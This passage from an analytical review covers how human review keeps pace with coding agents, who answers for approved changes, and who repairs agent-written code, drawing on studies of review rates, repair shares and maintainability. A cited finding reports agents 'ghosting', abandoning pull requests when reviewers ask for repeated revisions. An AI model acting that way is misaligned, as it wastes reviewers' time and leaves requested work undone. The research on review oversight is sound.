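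| 40 | 2 | 15 minutes | 50% |
| 60 | 3 | 10 minutes | 33% |
| 200 | 10 | 3 minutes | 10% |

To spend 30 minutes on each of the 60 daily changes, the team would need fifteen reviewers working two hours a day, or its current five reviewers would each have to work six.

Romanchuk and Bondar think that adding automated tests makes this worse. A busy reviewer can check that ten tests passed more quickly than she can read the code, so each new test gives her another reason not to read it. After a failure, she points to the tests, but they rest on the agent's own report that it had finished. Everyone followed the procedure, yet nobody both approved the change and understood it.

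They see three options. The company can slow its agents down until people can keep up. It can make someone answer for whole batches of changes, or for a system, rather than for each change. Or it can openly let machines approve changes and treat the results as its own liability, which is close to what supporters of operator liability want.

The paper contains no data, and Romanchuk and Bondar say the argument needs none, since for any fixed H there is some G that exceeds it. That is true, but it shows only that a vacuum is possible. A team can merge less than its agents are able to write, and it can spend more time on some changes than on others. The five reviewers could read the 20 riskiest of the 60 changes and knowingly merge the other 40 without reading them. Someone could then answer for each of the 20, and whoever chose that policy could answer for the rest.

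### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to G and H at a mid-sized software firm. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set the goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with AI. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests up to April 2026. By then the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load had about doubled.

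The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share on which a human reviewer commented fell from 39 to 21 percent. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without a comment. If comments are a rough sign of close reading, H per reviewer hardly changed. In that case the commented share should have fallen to about 19 percent (39 × 1.5 ÷ 3.1), close to the 21 percent He and colleagues found.

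The best available support for the model comes from one company with an unusual target. The researchers saw no rise in the share of changes that undid earlier ones, and no clear sign of extra bug fixes in the two weeks after a merge. They warn that these measures miss many defects. A reviewer who approves without commenting may have read the code and found nothing wrong.

### What reviewers did before AI

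Approval was weak evidence of understanding long before agents wrote code. Farrag and Saber cite several studies from before then. Bacchelli and Bird sorted 570 review comments at Microsoft and found that 14 percent concerned defects, half as many as suggested code improvements. Czerwonka and colleagues found that about 15 percent of comments concerned possible defects. At Google, Sadowski and colleagues found that more than 80 percent of changes went through at most one round of comments. These findings show that quick approval with little discussion was normal, though the reviewers were not necessarily careless, since most of the changes may have been fine.

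How much people took part in review may have mattered. In three open-source projects, McIntosh and colleagues found more defects after release in parts of the code where few people had taken part in review, including parts where reviewers had approved changes without discussion.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. Of these, 61.4 percent had no recorded review by a human or an AI, and nearly 23 percent had only AI reviews, so about 84 percent had no recorded human review.

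People reviewed human work in the same projects about as often. In projects with both kinds of pull request, they took part in reviewing 30.1 percent of the agents' and 30.8 percent of the humans'. But about a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, for instance to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2 percent on humans' pull requests. Duma and colleagues also count an approval without a comment as no review, because they can't tell the two apart, and they don't separate the pull requests that somebody merged from those that nobody wanted. So one can't tell from their figures how much agent-written code entered these projects unread.

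Hand inspection gives a similar result. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) excluded pull requests that only bots had reviewed. Farrag and Saber report that only 15.4 percent of the merged pull requests in its hand-checked sample showed explicit involvement by a reviewer.

Human review seems to depend more on the volume of code than on who wrote it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) followed between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter in open-source AI projects. People typically reviewed AI-written ones about 8 percentage points less often, but the difference disappeared once the analysis weighted the figures by contributor. The review rate fell below 30 percent for people running fleets of agents. Human comments per thousand changed lines declined for all kinds of pull request. This fits Romanchuk and Bondar's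 account fairly well, because a reviewer short of time has less time for everyone's code.

### What an approval leaves behind

If Marsh did read the calendar change carefully, she would have trouble proving it. In August 2026, Farrag and Saber archived 121 documents, 107 of them distinct. The documents covered four coding tools (GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code), the controls projects can apply to them, and the providers' terms. Farrag and Saber followed a change through nine events, from assigning the task to putting the code into use. At each event they asked who may act, who acted, who must check, who bears the consequences and what record remains.

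A second person repeated part of the classification without seeing the first answers and agreed on 23 of 25 decisions. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.81 for whether a control forces somebody to check and 0.75 for who does the checking. Both values are rough because they are based on only 13 and 12 decisions, respectively. The two disagreements concerned one page that had failed to download, and the second coder was right to doubt it.

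The providers mostly tell users in their terms to check what the agent produces, but none of the documents describes a record showing that a user did so. Where GitHub requires a person to click before the automated tests run on an agent's code, that person can click without reading the code. The records that do exist vary greatly in how long they last.

| Record | How long it lasts | What it shows |
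|---|---|---|
| Commit, pull request and merge | No stated limit | What changed, and under which account |
| Submitted review, in GitHub's audit log | 180 days | That somebody submitted a review, but not whether it was an approval |
| Test run still waiting for approval | 30 days | That nobody has yet allowed the tests to run |
| Git events, in the same audit log | 7 days | That an account transferred code |
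| Cursor's identity token for an agent's run | 5 minutes | Which run made a request |
| The user's own check of the code | No record | Nothing |

Farrag and Saber conclude that seven months after a merge, nobody could tell from these records who had endorsed a change. That is probably too strong for an ordinary project, because the pull request page also lists reviews, which researchers such as Duma and colleagues retrieve from GitHub. But the page shows only that Marsh approved the change, not what she looked at.

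Cursor's documentation describes an agent that can approve pull requests it rates below a risk level the user has set, while Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating the agent's suggestions. An automation with approval rights runs with the credentials of the person who configured it until a team takes it over. On 1 September 2026, GitHub announced that administrators could let Copilot's code review count as an approval, although the setting is off by default. The person responsible in such a case has chosen a threshold, perhaps months earlier, and may never have seen the change. It would be fair to ask her why she set the threshold so high, but there would be no point in asking her about the details of the change if she hadn't seen it.

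Farrag and Saber also made eight claims that a vendor's documentation lacked something. Other readers checked the pages and refuted five of those claims. The finding about missing records is the same kind of claim, and it survived those checks. It is best taken as the result of a careful search, and it covers what vendors document, not everything their products store or what teams do. Some people would add that such a record is not worth having, because reading leaves no natural trace and a compulsory form would mainly prove that somebody had filled it in.

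### Whether people feel that the work is theirs

Records can't show whether approvers think of the code as their own, so researchers have asked them. The answer matters for upkeep because developers in earlier research, cited by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, said they repaired their own code mainly because they felt responsible for it.

In *Whose Code Is It?*, Seo, Deldari and Mentis (2026) had each participant program with an AI assistant at three levels of autonomy, from minimal help to writing the complete code. The more the AI wrote, the less the developers felt that the code belonged to them. They also felt less responsible at the medium and high levels than at the low one, though they still felt some responsibility at every level. Yet they were equally willing at all three levels to accept accountability for code in real use. So people can feel less ownership of the work and still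 agree to answer for it, which is all that a sign-off requires. An experiment of this kind can't show whether they would keep that promise two years later.

Students show a similar loss. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who used the chatbot regarded 45 percent of the code they submitted as their own, compared with 81 percent in the group without AI. In *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), 33 students had agents write the specification and the code, and rated their knowledge of the code lower than any other aspect of ownership. Knowing the code matters more for taking responsibility than feeling attached to it, since Lind could explain the calendar change without feeling proud of it.

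Developers often can't explain the code they approve. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Half agreed that they sometimes approve code they do not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, and 69 percent said that reading line by line cannot keep up with what agents write. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 35 percent of the developers surveyed worried that their reviews were shallow, and one interviewee said that "lots of people just rubber stamp PRs". People describing their own habits are unlikely to exaggerate this fault.

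### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Madeleine Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when such a system fails, despite having little real control over it. That person protects the system and the company behind it. Farrag and Saber think agent-written code carries this risk because the record lists the agent as the author while the terms leave the user responsible.

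Lind is a poor example of a crumple zone because nobody made him submit the change. Marsh had nearly as much control, since she could have closed the pull request.

The term fits better when refusing to approve work would cause problems. An engineer at the company with the doubled target could have spent an hour on every review, but her colleagues' work would have piled up. One interviewee in *Level Up!* said that code review is "not factored into anything", which suggests that careful reviewers there get little credit for the time. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who approved code they did not understand also tended to feel more pressure to keep up with others, although the link was weak. If the engineer approves the clock rules in three minutes and the company then blames her, the blame protects the manager who set the target.

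A company can therefore test whether it has built a crumple zone by asking what happens to a reviewer who says "I haven't had time to understand this". If she can hold the change back without being penalized, her approval is her own decision; otherwise, whoever set the pace should also answer for the approvals.

### A signature without understanding

Defenders of sign-off can accept most of this evidence, since they claim only that a signature determines who must answer for the work and gives that person a reason to be careful. Contracts work similarly. People are usually bound by a contract they sign without reading, and knowing this leads some to read before they sign.

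The first half of this reply is sound. Bovens's definition of accountability does not require the actor to have understood what it was doing. If Marsh merged the change without reading it, the clinics can ask her why, and "I trusted the tests" is an answer they can judge. Romanchuk and Bondar say that responsibility cannot be attributed in such a case, because they think it requires capacity as well as authority. That requirement makes sense for blame, since it is unfair to blame someone for missing what she had no time to see, but it is too strict for deciding who must explain a mistake and help put it right.

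Whether sign-off makes people careful is less certain. A survey of 448 Microsoft developers, cited by Wu and colleagues, supports the defenders, because respondents said they would accept less autonomy from AI where they were responsible for the outcome. But in Wu and colleagues' own survey, 46 percent worried about being held responsible for code that they did not fully understand or that no longer felt like theirs, and half approved code they did not fully understand. Respondents who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were no more careful. Seventy percent of them often approved some agent actions, such as running commands or opening files, without looking closely, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. Heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more, but the difference remained after the researchers accounted for how much people used agents.

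The threat of consequences can only change what a person controls. Lind decides how many changes he submits, so he can submit only as many as he can read. A volunteer maintainer who may close pull requests unread can likewise merge only what she has time to read, which is Romanchuk and Bondar's first way out. An employee with a quota can't limit her work this way, and naming her on more changes will mostly add to her worries. The reply therefore works much better for a free software project that can refuse changes than for a company that counts merged pull requests.

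A visible owner may also help reviewers decide where to spend their time. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports how 239 people with experience of code review said they would treat AI-written pull requests. They did not reject them for being AI-written. Their willingness to review depended on things such as a limited scope, a reason that fitted the project, a responsive contributor, and an identifiable person to own the code after the merge. The respondents were describing their intentions and may behave differently in practice, but their answers suggest that a name is useful to reviewers even when it doesn't show that the named person understands the code.

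### What evidence would settle it

The defenders and the critics make different predictions, and an experiment could test them. Researchers could plant known faults, such as copied clock rules, in agent-written changes and give reviewers either 15 or 60 changes a day. They would tell half the reviewers that somebody would question them about their approvals three months later. If those reviewers caught clearly more faults than the others even at 60 a day, sign-off would deserve much of the trust that supporters of the submitter view place in it. If expecting questions helped at 15 but made no difference at 60, Romanchuk and Bondar would be right about busy teams, and companies would have to limit how many changes reviewers receive or make somebody answer for the whole system. The reviewers' answers would also show how many of them could explain what they had approved.

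Farrag and Saber suggest studying existing projects by combining the history of each change with the controls in force at the time. They predict the least recorded human involvement at steps that the terms don't cover and that have no record of a check, and the most where a documented control forces someone to act. To learn whether that involvement helps, researchers would also need to follow the merged changes until they fail or somebody replaces them, as McIntosh and colleagues did with releases before AI. Two weeks is too short, and even a study that ended a year after Marsh's merge would have counted the calendar change as a success, whether or not she had read it.

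## Who repairs agent-written code, and at what cost

Whether or not anyone read the clock rules before the merge, somebody has to repair them once the bookings go wrong. Helen Marsh would have little reason to refuse agents' changes because of the upkeep if agents reliably returned to fix them and they needed no more care than a programmer's. Refusing would be easier to defend if the repairs usually fell to maintainers. Researchers have started to count who does this work, mostly from project histories on GitHub, and two of their main figures seem to conflict. One study found that agents made about 70 percent of the fixes to their own changes, while another found that people made 83 percent of all later changes to agent-written files.

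### What people do about their own faults

Developers fix only about half of their own defects, so Peter Lind might not have repaired the calendar even if he had written every line himself. In the older studies that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite, developers fixed 55.7 percent of their own single-statement bugs and 46 percent of 8,033 bugs that automated tools found by feeding programs random input. They also made about half of the repairs to technical debt, meaning shortcuts that make code harder to work on later.

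Human authors also leave projects, and in 2016 Rigby and colleagues studied what happens when they do, using Google's Chrome browser and a project at the telecoms company Avaya. According to Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, experienced insiders take over a departed author's code, which they can do because they gained their experience while the author was still active. So the fair comparison for an agent is a person who repairs about half of her own faults and often leaves behind colleagues who know something about the rest.

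### Fixes in the first month

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for follow-up fixes, which are changes that repair a fault introduced by an earlier merged change. They used AIDev, a public collection of pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub, with some human ones for comparison. They followed 6,774 merged changes from five agent products and 5,044 from people.

For each pull request, the researchers searched for a later one that the same project had merged within 30 days, that the dataset labelled as a fix, and that edited at least one of the same files. They ignored files that nearly every change touches, such as changelogs. Because two changes can edit the same file for unrelated reasons, two of the researchers separately judged whether the later change in each of 50 candidate pairs repaired a specific problem that the earlier one had introduced. They agreed on 45. A language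 model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged the remaining 4,716 pairs. One of the researchers then checked 100 further pairs and confirmed 54 of the 60 that the model had called fixes.

Of the agents' changes that the researchers could follow for the full 30 days, 22.9 percent had a candidate fix, but only 4.5 percent had a verified one.

In the period covered by both the human and agent data, 3.68 percent of agents' changes needed a verified fix, compared with 2.34 percent of people's. Within the 218 projects that had both kinds of change, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for an agent's change as for a person's (95 percent confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Of the verified fixes to agents' changes, 69.6 percent came from the same agent product that wrote the change, 27.4 percent came from people, and the rest came from other agents. People made 89.1 percent of the fixes to human-written changes.

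The table applies those shares to 1,000 merged changes of each kind. It is approximate because the shares for agents cover a slightly longer period than the fix rates.

| Out of 1,000 merged changes | Written by agents | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Needed a fix within 30 days | 36.8 | 23.4 |
| Fixed by the same agent product | 25.6 | Does not apply |
| Fixed by a person | 10.1 | 20.8 |
| Fixed by another agent (for people's changes, any agent) | 1.1 | 2.6 |

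Agents' changes needed about 13 more fixes per thousand, but people had to supply only half as many. Someone still has to review the fixes that agents supply. At the four hours per review in the calendar example, 13 extra fixes would add about 54 hours to the 4,000 hours needed to review the thousand changes, or roughly three minutes per change. Early repairs are therefore a small part of the time it takes to accept agents' work. Upkeep in later years could take far more time, but a study that stops after 30 days can't measure it.

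### Changes over six months

Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, followed files for longer. They took up to ten agent-written files from each of 100 popular projects and an equal number that people had created in the same projects over the same period, 508 of each in total. They collected every later commit to those files through January 2026, so each file was followed for at least six months.

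In the first month, the agent-written files received about half as many commits as the human-written ones, but from the fourth month the counts were much closer. Bug fixes made up 11.7 percent of the later commits to agent-written files and 16.8 percent of those to human-written files. New features were more common in the agent-written files.

This could mean that the agents wrote good code, but Sawada and colleagues warn that developers may avoid files they find hard to understand, and that some files may be unused. Projects may also give agents less important work.

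People made 1,284 of the 1,543 later commits to the agents' files (83.2 percent), compared with 93 percent of the commits to human-written files. Agents therefore did a somewhat larger share of the work on code that agents had written.

### How both findings can hold

The two studies measured different things. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues covered 30 days, when the person who ordered the work is probably still thinking about it. They counted only repairs of a specific fault and credited each repair to whoever opened the pull request. Sawada and colleagues covered at least six months. They counted every commit, including those that added new features, and attributed each one by the committer's name.

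They also left out Codex, OpenAI's agent, because its commits carry the developer's name instead of its own. The samples therefore differ, but this omission can't explain the gap. People had to fix Codex's changes more often than any other major product's, and without Codex the same-agent share in Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' data would rise from about 70 to 79 percent.

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, tested some of the other differences on one set of data. They examined 2,070 later commits that modified agent-written lines in 215 projects and found that people had made 87.7 percent of them. When they counted pull requests within 30 days instead, the agents' share rose from 14 to 26 percent for Devin, an agent that takes on whole tasks by itself, but only from 11 to 13 percent for the other products. The agents' share stayed below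 half for every unit and period they tested. When an agent did follow up, it was nearly always the one that had written the code.

The length of the study and the unit explain only part of the disagreement. Rahman and colleagues suspect that most of the remainder comes from counting only verified fixes, but their figures suggest that this doesn't fully explain the remainder either. The language models they used to classify commits labelled roughly 15 percent of agent-made changes to Devin's code as fixes, compared with about 25 percent of human-made changes. Since people made six times as many changes, agents would have made only about a tenth of the fixes to Devin's code over the whole period.

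Another likely reason is that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues searched for fixes only among the pull requests in their dataset, which includes just a sample of people's pull requests and ends a month earlier for people than for agents. The search could not find a fix that a person made in July 2025 or committed without a pull request. This probably makes the agents' share of the repairs look too high. It may also exaggerate the 1.62, because people did most of the repairs to human-written changes, so the search would have missed more of those repairs.

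It appears that when an agent's change breaks soon after the merge, the same product often fixes it, and people do most of the work after that.

### Who "the same agent" is

In these studies, "the same agent" means the same product. A fix from Copilot counts as Copilot repairing its own work even if it came from a new session on a different model with no memory of the first change. A person may also have asked for the fix.

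Rahman and colleagues looked more closely at 20 cases in which Devin changed its own code. In 14 of them, Devin was still doing the work of the original pull request. Seven of those continued the same feature or fix, and seven were the next item in a series, usually for the same requester. Devin typically returned to its code within three days, while Copilot took about six weeks. Of the 20 Copilot cases, 14 were later maintenance, such as adding a feature. These samples are small, and 12 of the Copilot cases come from one project.

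In many of Devin's cases, then, it was the person giving the instructions who returned. If Lind notices a fault in the calendar and gives it to the agent to fix, the statistics count this as an agent repairing its own work. If he has left the project, the agent won't return to the code unless somebody else asks it to or has set it up to look for faults.

The label "human" is equally imprecise. Sawada and colleagues could not detect AI help that developers had not declared, so some of the 83 percent attributed to humans may be agents' work. When Rahman and colleagues also counted commits that listed an agent as co-author, the human share fell from 87.7 to 83.7 percent.

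More importantly for maintainers, neither study separates maintenance by the person who submitted the agent's change from maintenance by anyone else. Both studies would count a file as maintained by humans whether Lind keeps maintaining it or leaves it to Marsh. The argument for refusing agents' work depends on which is more common, and nobody has measured that.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also worry about agents that do repair their own code. A programmer who fixes a colleague's mistake learns something about the program, and may be able to take it over when the colleague leaves. If an agent both writes and fixes the code, nobody learns about the program that way. A high rate of self-repair might save Marsh time this year but leave her with fewer people to ask about the code in two years.

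An agent can also fail to return before the merge. Minh and colleagues, cited by Sawada and colleagues, found that agents handle narrow tasks well but often fail when a reviewer asks for repeated revisions. They may abandon the pull request when the feedback is subjective, which the researchers call "ghosting". An abandoned pull request leaves no code to maintain, but it wastes the time the reviewer spent commenting. Difficult pull requests that do get merged also deserve watching. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that, within a project, an agent's change that took ten times as many commits to finish as another had about six times the odds of needing a fix afterwards.

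### Whether agents' code needs more care

Developers changed a smaller share of agent-written lines than of human-written ones in an earlier study, which counts against the suggestion in some industry reports that agents' code is disposable. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 648,959 lines from the merge until somebody changed or deleted them, or until the end of 2025. By then developers had modified 28.0 percent of the agents' lines and 34.5 percent of the human-written ones. The hazard ratio was 0.83, meaning that at any given moment an untouched agent line was 17 percent less likely to change than an untouched human line in the same project. The ratio was 0.76 for Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code together, and 0.95 for Devin, which is too close to 1 to show a difference.

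These ratios depend on counting every pull request equally. Rahman and colleagues show why with a hypothetical project of 100 pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which somebody reformats a week later, and the other 99 add ten lines each, which nobody changes. Developers have then modified 91 percent of the lines but only 1 percent of the pull requests. When the researchers counted every line in their actual data equally, the difference between agents and people was no longer statistically significant.

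In their later study, Rahman and colleagues ran 88 versions of the comparison, varying such choices. Code from the four supervised products lasted longer than human code in 24 of 44 versions and less time in only one, mostly because of Copilot. The result for Devin depended heavily on the statistics. In comparisons across projects, developers changed Devin's code sooner than human code in 15 of 22 versions if every line counted as independent evidence. That fell to 3 versions once they allowed for lines in the same project tending to change together, about as many as they got by shuffling the labels at random.

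How long code survives is a doubtful sign of its quality, and the reasons for changing it are more informative. The newest data come from *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026), which covers 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. Xia and Miller found that developers changed agents' code about as often as human code overall, but made corrective changes, such as bug fixes, at a 46 percent higher rate. Projects with a larger share of agent-written code in one month tended to need more corrective work in the next, including work by people. This extra burden was greater in projects that merged more changes without review, by about 6 percent for each additional 10 percentage points of unreviewed merges. This is a correlation, and projects that skip review may be careless in other ways.

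Rahman and colleagues could not confirm the 46 percent figure on their own, older data. The corrective rate for agents' code was 32 percent lower than for human code when they sorted commits by keywords, but 37 percent higher when language models sorted them. Neither result was statistically significant.

Agents rank differently again by reverts, in which a project undoes a change. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) followed merged changes for 90 days and found reverts after 11.5 percent of people's changes, 6.1 percent of Codex's and 14.5 percent of Devin's. The other three agents' rates did not differ clearly from people's. Yet in Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' data, Codex had the highest rate of verified fixes. Kraishan identified reverts from the messages on later commits to the file that each change had edited most, so some may have undone a different change to that file. A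 maintainer should probably not choose an agent based on either ranking.

Overall, the evidence favours a modestly higher rate of repair for agents' code, mainly because the newest and largest comparison suggests one. The evidence does not support the idea that developers soon throw the code away.

### Faults that stay

Counting repairs misses the faults that nobody has repaired. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, searched for these with static analysis, which looks for suspicious patterns in code without running it. They compared the code before and after each of 302,579 commits that carried an AI tool's mark, and found 484,366 new issues. Most were minor, such as unused variables, but about 29,000 could make a program fail. In one case, Devin wrote code that passed a variable it had never defined, and the project's maintainer took 42 days to fix the error.

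Of the issues that Liu and colleagues could track, 22.7 percent were still in the latest version of the code. The share differed little by age, at 21.3 percent for issues less than three months old and 22.8 percent for those more than nine months old. This may be because developers remove most issues early or not at all, although the tools and projects in each age group also differ.

The study has no human comparison, so it can't show that agents leave more issues behind than people do. The AI tools' commits removed slightly more minor issues than they added, but added more correctness and security issues than they removed. The analysis would also have missed the clock rules, which look like an ordinary table of correct values until a government changes the rules.

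### When another agent takes over

Two years after the merge, the quickest help Marsh can get will probably be from another agent. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents have more trouble building on agents' code than on people's.

The experiment used 1,377 programming tasks, each with a real issue and tests that show whether a solution works. For each task, an agent rewrote the relevant functions after their contents had been removed. The new version had to pass the tests of existing behaviour and still fail the tests for the issue, so that it did the same job as the programmers' version. The agent then tried to resolve the issue twice, once starting from the programmers' code and once from its own. The table gives the difference in success rate, in percentage points. A minus sign means the agent did worse starting from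 agent-written code.

| Set of tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Agents did worse on agent-written code than on programmers' code in 12 of the 16 comparisons. GLM's success rate on SWE-Bench Pro fell the most, from 45.2 to 32.0 percent. Some of these results mean little by themselves, since each model tried each task once and the FeatBench comparison rests on only 16 tasks. The overall pattern is more convincing. Across all the models, there were 454 cases where an agent succeeded from one starting point and failed from the other, and in 64.3 percent of them it succeeded from the programmers' code.

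Attempts were more likely to fail when the agent had changed how the code checked its input or handled errors, for example by supplying an empty value where the programmers' version would have stopped with an error. Both versions passed the same tests, so a maintainer who relied on those tests would not have seen the difference. But a language model that examined the failures traced only about a fifth of them to such a change. The usual measures of the first version's complexity and length did not predict which attempts would fail.

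Patel and colleagues did not test people working on agents' code. Their result also covers only two steps, and a program that agents have edited for years might drift further or benefit from repeated repairs. For Marsh, the result suggests that another agent could probably fix the clock rules, but that she should check more than whether the old tests still pass.

### A study that outlasts the models

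Most of these figures describe old agents. The agent pull requests in AIDev date from December 2024 to July 2025, so the models that wrote them all predate the August 2025 version of Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic has already retired. Liu and colleagues' data run to March 2026 and Xia and Miller's to May 2026. Newer agents may write better code or take on harder tasks that go wrong in other ways. None of the studies follows code for two years, and none compares how well projects maintain code before and after the model that wrote it is retired.

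A study that did so would have to start at the merge, because some of the information can't be recovered later. For each change, researchers would need to record the product, the exact model, the session and the operator. With Codex, for example, nobody can tell the agent's work from the developer's by looking at the commit alone.

They would then track changes by agents and people in the same projects for at least three years. Providers retire models on different dates, which allows a comparison. Suppose one model retires in March and another stays available until December. If repairs to the first model's code become slower or less successful between those dates, while repairs to the second model's code do not, losing the first model probably matters. If nothing changes, a newer model can repair the code just as well from the code and its records, and keeping the old model available would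 do little to improve repairs.

For each repair, the study should record who noticed the fault, who asked for the fix, who wrote and reviewed it, and how many hours each of them spent. Existing studies count commits and pull requests, which don't show how long a fix took. Researchers should also ask the person in charge of the repair whether she could find out why the original code was written that way. They would also have to check whether anyone still uses each program, because an unrepaired fault in an abandoned project looks the same in the data as code that never needed fixing.

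Studies comparing how often developers change agent and human code would benefit more from adding projects than from adding lines of code. Rahman and colleagues had more than 87,000 lines from Devin, but only 31 projects that contained both Devin's code and people's. With so few projects, they could have detected a difference only if developers changed Devin's code at more than three times the rate for human code, or less than a third of it. The oldest agent changes in AIDev will be two years old on 24 December 2026, so researchers could soon begin with those, although nobody recorded at the time which model wrote each one.
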